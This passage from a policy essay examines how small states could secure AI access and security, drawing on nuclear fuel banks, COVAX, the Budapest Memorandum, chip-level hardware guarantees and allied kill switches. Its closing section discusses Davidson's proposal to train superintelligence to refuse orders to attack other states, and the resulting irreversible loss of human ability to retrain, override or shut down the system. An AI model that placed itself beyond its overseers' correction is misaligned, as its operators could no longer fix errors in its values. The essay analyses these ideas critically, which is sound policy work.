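These conditions would have excluded India when the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, because India did not accept full inspection. They would exclude Iran now. The bank therefore protects a state that loses its supply because of a commercial failure, a war or an unrelated political quarrel, but not one whose supplier suspects it of seeking weapons. Taiwan could not use it either, because Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA.

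The bank depends partly on suppliers, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that helped to fund it, called it the first international fuel bank outside any one country's control, according to The Astana Times. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019) reports that Russia enriched nearly half of the stock. The IAEA also needed an agreement with Russia to move uranium across Russian territory. A buyer would also need a company to turn the uranium into fuel that fits its reactor.

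The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant's operator as saying that no country had asked for any of the fuel. This may mean that the market works well and the bank was never needed. It may also mean that suppliers see less point in threatening a customer that has a reserve. The lack of requests is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

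Suppliers have reason to restrict access because peaceful nuclear help can lead to weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. He argues that civilian programmes train engineers and provide materials, which make a bomb cheaper and more tempting.

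Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks the type of help matters more. In his research, the dangerous transfers were weapon designs and the means to make bomb material, rather than ordinary reactors or training. Critics also point out that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so the help may reflect its plans more than cause them. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but nobody can observe a government's secret intentions.

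Nicholas Miller reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Their programmes gave them skills useful for weapons work, but also made secret work easier to detect and gave them more to lose from sanctions. Taiwan, for example, relied on American fuel and protection, which made it hard to resist when the United States pressed it in the 1970s and again in 1988 to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

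If Miller is right, access and non-proliferation can support each other, partly because the supplier can take the access away. The more secure a small state's access becomes, the less the supplier can use it to restrain that state, so suppliers will resist giving away the most dangerous technology permanently. Kroenig's distinction supports the advice of Dennis and colleagues to begin by sharing AI for specific purposes such as health care, and suggests that leading states could accept the risk of making that access permanent.

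### COVAX and the problem of scarcity

Uranium was usually plentiful, so the nuclear cases provide little evidence of what suppliers do when they want the product for themselves. Covid vaccines are a better test. In 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries. It aimed to have two billion doses by the end of 2021.

By the middle of 2021 COVAX had shipped only about 90 million doses. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had enough money to compete, and India was keeping its production at home. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, in a shipment to Rwanda. By the time it closed at the end of 2023 it had delivered nearly two billion, roughly meeting its original target two years late. Many of the later doses were donations, and poor countries had to turn some down because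 they were about to expire.

COVAX saved a great many lives, and most poor countries would have done worse without it, but it could not get them vaccines first. Even Taiwan struggled to get doses, although it made chips that other countries badly wanted. In January 2021 Germany asked Taiwan for help with a shortage of car chips, and Taiwan asked Germany for help getting vaccines. Its first doses from the German company BioNTech did not arrive until September. Computing power is also scarce, and a promise to share it "when available" could leave small states waiting through the years when AI changes fastest.

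### Nuclear fuel and AI compared

| | Nuclear fuel | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Uranium keeps for decades | Weights keep perfectly but fall behind; chips wear out and become outdated |
| Remote shut-off | Impossible once the fuel is in the reactor | Immediate for hosted models; possible for chips built to allow it |
| Ease of copying | Every tonne takes new uranium and enrichment | Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but running them takes chips |
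| Inspection | Inspectors can weigh and seal material | They can count chips, but not easily judge what a model can do |
| Suppliers | A few large enrichers in several countries | Frontier developers in two countries, with open-weight models as alternatives |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, for which there are substitutes | Potentially useful in most kinds of work |

The differences in the first two rows make an AI cut-off more dangerous than a nuclear one. A reactor normally runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. India had years of warning about Tarapur, while users of Fable 5 had none. Chips could become as easy to switch off as access to a model if they needed the regular authorisation that Belfield and others have proposed.

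Unlike nuclear fuel, an AI model can be copied, which helps small states. If India had been able to duplicate one shipment of fuel, the American embargo would have had little effect on its supply. A country with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can make as many more as its machines can run. Suppliers prefer to offer only hosted access to their best models because they can be copied so easily.

Chips are easier to inspect than models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites earlier research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and both can measure it. But governments also have to decide how much is dangerous. The proposals compared in the paper set their first limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and better algorithms keep making any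 fixed limit less useful. Uranium enrichment has clearer levels because the physics of a bomb doesn't change.

Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. A cartel of chip suppliers would therefore be easier to organise than one of nuclear suppliers, and harder for buyers to get around. States are better placed in software, because they can already choose among several open-weight models.

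The most useful lesson from Tarapur is that a state should negotiate the right to change supplier before it relies on one. A good AI contract would have no exclusivity clause, would keep the terms fixed for existing users if the law in the supplier's country changed, and would give months of notice. The supplier's government could still override the contract, but the notice clause would at least give officials a strong argument for a transition period, which foreigners did not get in June 2026. The lesson from Eurodif is that a state should ask for a physical copy of the model or reserved machines, and not treat shares in the supplier as a substitute.

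### Whether AI could have its own fuel bank

An AI bank would need models, machines to run them and a rule for releasing them. Models would be the easiest of these to get. The bank could immediately store today's best open-weight models, without asking their developers, and replace them as better ones appeared. Developers of closed models could also deposit weights with it, much as software companies sometimes leave their source code with a third party in case they stop supporting a customer. But governments would probably block deposits of the most dangerous models.

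A bank of AI chips would cost much more to maintain than a bank of uranium. At 2025 prices, the fuel bank's $150 million would buy roughly 4,800 Nvidia H100s, enough for 75 of the 64-chip set-ups that Kimi K3 needs, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. If the chips lasted five years, replacing them would cost another $30 million a year. The bank could keep some hospitals, courts and emergency services working while their governments found another supplier, but it would not run a country's whole economy.

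Because a model can be copied, any number of countries could use the bank's model until its machines were full, whereas each country's purchase of uranium leaves less for the next. The hardest case would therefore be a cut-off that affected every foreigner at once, like the one in June 2026. The bank would need to decide in advance how much computing each member could use, or the richest members would probably get most of it, as rich countries did with vaccines.

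The bank's most likely point of failure is its release rule. If members had to be in good standing with the leading powers, the bank would have the same weakness as the fuel bank: it would refuse the states whose suppliers had turned against them. If it helped everyone, the suppliers would see it as a way around their export controls and might refuse to sell it chips. A workable rule would open the reserve automatically when a member lost a service, limit the reserve to older models and listed public uses, and let the bank's own staff block dangerous requests. The leading powers would lose little by accepting this, since similar models would already be public.

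The bank's machines should be in several countries, as Baruch proposed for atomic plants, so that no host could close all of it. Singapore has the engineers to run one site, but it would need an American licence for the chips. Taiwan could manufacture the chips and should insist that the bank admit it without requiring UN membership. Rwanda would have the most to gain, since it could not afford a comparable reserve alone. Its ministries could test the bank's models every year before they needed them.

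## Whether promises of security to weaker states can be made binding

A state conquered by an invader may wait decades to regain its independence, whereas one that loses its fuel supplier can look for another, as India did after Tarapur. Governments try to prevent conquest with security assurances, which are promises not to attack another state, or to help it if someone else does. If one country gains a large lead in AI, small states will depend more on these promises. How far they can rely on them depends partly on why so many weak states have survived until now.

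### How weak states have survived

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death in *The Return of Conquest* (2022) as a state's "formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". About 43 states died between 1816 and 1945, or one every three years on average. The world then had only about a third as many states as now, and around a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, sometimes after decades. Estonia, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, became independent again in 1991.

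Fazal's statistical study *State Death in the International System* (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, while a state's power had only a tenuous link to its survival. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could convincingly promise to leave it alone. Lemke's *How States Die* uses a wider definition of a state, which adds many more deaths, and also finds that strength did not predict survival.

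Taiwan is roughly in the position of a buffer between rivals today, because the United States and China each fear what the other could do with Taiwan's chip plants. Rwanda does not lie between the AI powers, and its conflicts are with its neighbours. Singapore trades with both rivals, but Fazal's history suggests that trade alone is weak protection. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers lost their independence more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that also hosted the colonial powers' embassies. The embassies may have reflected respect more than they provided safety, since Europeans opened them in states they already accepted as legitimate.

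Violent state death almost ceased after 1945, but smaller seizures of territory did not. Dan Altman of Georgia State University has collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his latest book. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that attackers now more often grab a small region, preferably with few people and no garrison, and try to avoid a war. They sometimes miscalculate, as Argentina did in 1982 when it seized the Falkland Islands, home to about 1,800 people. Britain sent a fleet to retake the islands.

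### Why conquest became rare, and what AI could change

Fazal argues that the conquest of whole states became rare in large part because of a norm against it. Governments wrote the norm into the UN Charter, and the United States enforced it, most clearly when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Altman doubts that the norm did so much, because governments kept seizing small pieces of land, which a rule against taking territory should also have stopped. He thinks they mainly avoid aggression that is likely to start a war. His evidence is strongest on small seizures, and he agrees with Fazal that attempts to conquer whole states became rare.

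Conquest may also have become less worthwhile, since a country can now buy what it once had to seize. That helps explain why no country invades Singapore to take over its banking industry. Trade explains less about small seizures of land, because Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the material value of disputed land largely fails to predict such seizures. They suspect that military officers often seize territory to advance their careers.

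AI could weaken the fear of war most directly. A government whose drones did the fighting would lose fewer soldiers, and one with much better AI might expect to win before anyone could intervene. Defenders could use the same technology if their suppliers let them. Fazal finds that few occupations achieve their long-term political aims, and that conquered states are more likely to regain independence if their people resist. AI could make occupation easier, because automated surveillance could let an occupier watch a hostile population with far fewer troops.

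AI raises the value of a few places, above all Taiwan. A conqueror would currently need Taiwan's engineers to run the island's chip plants, along with machines and parts from the Netherlands and Japan. If AI could run the plants without the engineers, Taiwan would lose some of that protection. AI would do less to make Rwanda or Singapore worth invading. A government that can threaten to cut off a service also has less need to send an army.

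The norm against conquest depends on states that are able and willing to enforce it, and nobody could enforce it against a country strong enough to overpower all the others. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025) already describes the norm as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Holding the World Together* (Schultz, 2025) reviews the threats to today's borders but is more reassuring, estimating that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago. New disputes are extremely rare after two decades of peace. Most small states therefore have less to fear from their neighbours than the war in Ukraine suggests.

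Secure borders do not guarantee independence, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that states have complied well with the rules against taking territory and imposing treaties under threat of force, but less well with the ban on other uses of force, such as interventions to topple unfriendly governments. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it replaced the government but left the border unchanged. A country with a large lead in AI could replace a government less openly, for example by manipulating an election.

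### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal (Polskie Radio, 2025). Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use the weapons, much as a country may host a data centre that only a foreign company can operate. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and asked for security guarantees, which would have obliged others to defend it. It received only assurances, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Russia, Britain and the United States signed these assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and France and China gave similar ones separately.

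The table sets the main promises, from the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), beside what followed.

| Promise to Ukraine | Limit in the wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Respect its independence and borders, and not use force against it | Exception for self-defence | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022 |
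| Not use economic coercion to subordinate it | No test of what counts as coercion | Russia cut off gas in 2006 and 2009 and called both cases commercial disputes |
| Seek immediate help from the UN Security Council | Only if an attacker uses or threatens to use nuclear weapons | Russia has a veto there, and used it over Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 |
| Not use nuclear weapons against it | Exception if it joins a nuclear-armed state in an attack | Kept so far, despite Russian threats |
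| Consult if a question arises | No deadline, and no duty to agree | Russia stayed away from talks in March 2014 |

In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the signatories mostly "reaffirmed" commitments they had already made elsewhere. The memorandum provided for no inspectors, penalties or court. Britain and the United States did not promise to fight for Ukraine, but they later gave it far more weapons and money than the memorandum required.

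The Budapest Memorandum's clause against economic coercion is the closest precedent for a promise not to misuse control over AI, and it was the memorandum's easiest promise to evade. An AI supplier that wanted to put pressure on Estonia could restrict its access and blame a chip shortage or a security review, as Russia blamed unpaid bills when it cut off gas to Ukraine.

Russia's incentives also changed. In 1994 it was poor, needed Western loans and wanted the warheads removed from Ukraine. The last warheads left in 1996, and by 2014 Russia was richer and had rebuilt much of its army. Ukraine had its greatest leverage before it handed over the weapons, and in return it got promises that Russia would have to keep for decades.

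### Nuclear pledges and alliances

The nuclear powers have made similar promises to most other states. In 1995 all five recognised by the NPT declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none. All but China kept an exception for a state that joined a nuclear-armed ally in attacking them. A government can change such a declaration on its own. The United States limited its pledge in 2010 to states that comply with their non-proliferation duties, and Russia widened the conditions for using its nuclear weapons in 2024.

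Regional treaties offer firmer promises. Britain, China, France and Russia have ratified a protocol that forbids them to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which include Rwanda. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. Southeast Asian states, including Singapore, opened a similar protocol for signature in 1995, but no nuclear power had signed it as of 2024. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation and of world opinion probably explains this better than the pledges do.

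An alliance is a promise to act, and allies can back it with measures that are hard to fake. NATO's treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack, but only with "such action as it deems necessary". The British-led force stationed in Estonia since 2017 makes the promise easier to believe, because an invader would probably have to kill British soldiers.

Even a formal alliance may last only as long as the interests behind it. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and ended it on 1 January 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing. This did not breach the treaty, which either side could leave with a year's notice. Singapore's arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia commits them only to consult if Singapore is attacked, much like the last clause of the Budapest Memorandum. No great power is bound to defend Rwanda.

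### Why a rising state cannot easily bind itself

Promises of security to weaker states face what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise restraint, but it cannot easily stop its future leaders from breaking that promise once restraint is no longer in their interest.

Suppose a leading country and its partners share gains of 100 a year. The leader needs the partners' chips and bases, so they can hold out for 40. In five years it will need them much less, and they will be able to hold out for only 5. The leader can promise to keep paying 40, but its government in five years will decide whether to pay 40 or 5. The promise will last only while the leader would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, which is the same inequality, L > G, that applies to bargaining over access.

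Partners who foresee this have reason to demand more now, or to stop the leader from pulling ahead. A nuclear power might consider an attack, but a small state cannot, so it needs an arrangement that leaves the leader's future government unable to break the promise, or ensures that breaking it would harm the leader even as the leader grows stronger.

### An agreement before anyone knows who will lead

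*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that the United States and China agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

Each extra share adds less to a government's satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the share, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 4.5, while a one-in-five chance of 100% is worth 2. The government would prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to that gamble. The same arithmetic makes cheating less tempting. A winner that kept 80% would have a satisfaction of 8.9, and taking everything would raise it only to 10, a gain of 12%. A moderate penalty might therefore be enough to deter cheating. But a government that cares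 mainly about being stronger than its rivals would not value shares in this way, and might want everything.

Each side would have to believe it could lose. A government with a secret model far ahead of its rival's would have little reason to sign, or might sign knowing it would not have to rely on the deal. After the race, the loser would have to check that the winner was sharing, and the winner could break the agreement. The paper acknowledges that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share power, so the agreement would need something else to enforce it.

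A small state such as Rwanda will not build superintelligence first, so it cannot offer to give up a chance of winning in exchange for security. Small states could benefit from a deal between the two superpowers only if it included protection for everyone. Each superpower has some reason to include this, since it would not want its friends to be at the mercy of a victorious rival.

The major powers might also make deals with each other at small states' expense. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided eastern Europe between them, with Estonia on the Soviet side. Taiwan would have the most to fear from a similar deal. Small states should ask for any agreement to be public and to include a clause that lets them invoke it themselves.

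### Guarantees built into AI chips

The second remedy would use hardware to make promises harder to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for a British government research agency, proposes putting a second processor beside each powerful AI chip, inside a sealed case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. It would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments had approved them with digital signatures, so no government could change the rules alone.

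Such chips could support two kinds of promise. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state would limit its lead, for example by capping the size of its training runs or sharing its models. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it could pull ahead but would promise not to use its lead to threaten others. It might agree to deploy only drones whose AI refuses offensive missions, or not to develop technology that defeats nuclear deterrents.

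Aarne and Petrie consider the sovereignty version highly speculative. Inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to show that nobody was working on a new way to defeat nuclear weapons. It is also not always clear what counts as defence, since a strike on a missile base abroad could be defensive. They warn that by the time researchers discover a threatening technology that nobody foresaw, the weaker states may be too far behind to object. Weaker states should therefore prefer a balance-of-power guarantee and press for it early, while the leader will prefer to promise only sovereignty.

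Everyone would have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor for each device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. This would suit states that cannot design their own processors.

Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With ten compromised devices, the chance would be 1%, and one compromised device might be enough to steal a model. The inspections would work better against a large secret training programme than against a single theft.

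A country that makes its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing ordinary chips again, though others would have time to react. A secret flaw would be more dangerous, because a government that found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. It would then be the only government not bound by the rules.

The system could also be used to shut off a small state's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips should always allow any work on small clusters and permanently allow approved uses, such as running models that inspectors have found safe. Rwanda or Estonia should insist on this safeguard.

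The same hardware could help with access. A developer could place a model on another country's chips so that the country could use it privately but not copy or alter it, and the developer could not take it back. This would fall between hosted access and handing over the weights. Singapore could run such a model in its own data centres, but Rwanda would first need someone to supply the chips.

### Switches in allied hands

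Davidson's plan for Forethought includes a harsher way to enforce a bargain. Allies would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI, and if the United States withdrew that access, they could destroy its data centres. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks it would become realistic only once governments fully understood what superintelligence could do. A related idea is to build the data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space.

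Aarne and Petrie describe a milder version, in which AI chips need regular operating licences from several blocs and stop working if any bloc withholds its approval. They do not expect blocs to use this veto often. It is meant to give bargaining power to states that are falling behind.

The allies would need to know that the switches worked, that they covered every important data centre, and that the United States had no copy of its best models elsewhere. They could hardly test a switch that destroys things. The United States could undo the arrangement by building secret or well-defended sites, and a superintelligent system might help it do so.

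Requiring more allies to agree makes a mistaken shutdown less likely, but it also makes a shutdown after a real betrayal less likely. Suppose five allies hold switches, and each has a 1% chance a year of using its switch by mistake. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 5% a year. If three must act together, it falls to about one in 100,000, provided that their mistakes are independent. Now suppose that each ally, deciding independently, has only a 50% chance of acting after a real betrayal. The chance of a shutdown is then about 97% if one ally can act alone, but 50% if three must act together.

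Hackers could also take over a switch. In a crisis, an ally that feared losing its switch might use it early, and the United States might attack first to prevent that. A switch that only pauses the machines for a few days would be safer than one that destroys them, and a threat to use it would be easier to believe.

Taiwan and the Netherlands supply chips and chipmaking machines, and as a condition of supply they could ask for a switch that disables American AI data centres. Estonia has much less to trade, and would be reluctant to disable the data centres of the country that protects it from Russia. If the United States cut off AI access for Rwanda alone, larger allies would be unlikely to shut down American AI in response.

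### AI that refuses to attack other states

As a last resort, Davidson proposes that developers train superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order. He argues that the United States might give up little by this, because it could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

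*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if governments could verify that an AI system followed its model specification (the document that describes how it should behave), they could better judge how threatening it was and make treaties more easily.

Davidson has serious doubts about his own idea. For the promise to bind, the United States would have to be unable to attack however hard it tried. It could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, pass a law to override it, or bomb the data centres it ran on. In effect, Americans would have permanently handed military and political power to an AI, which he expects many of them would find insane.

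It would also be very hard to verify. Besides checking how developers had trained the system, inspectors would need to know whether people and other AI systems working together could ever overcome it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear moment after which humans could no longer take it back. Once that happened, nobody could correct a mistake the developers had made in the system's values.

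The developers would also have to decide what the system should refuse. A Chinese system that never attacked other states might still help to invade Taiwan, because Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a state. UN experts have reported that Rwandan troops support rebels in eastern Congo, so a system that refused all such operations would restrain Rwanda as well as protect it. A ban on attacks would not secure access to AI, so Davidson suggests also training the system to guarantee equal access. That would require an even larger transfer of power.

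Weaker versions are possible now. Davidson wants other countries to press for published specifications for the powerful AI that the US government uses, and for military AI designed to obey international law. Singapore's testers could help check whether models behave as their specifications describe. The US government could still change the rules, so small states would again depend on its word. But if outsiders could see which rules were in force, a change might give other states some warning of an attack.
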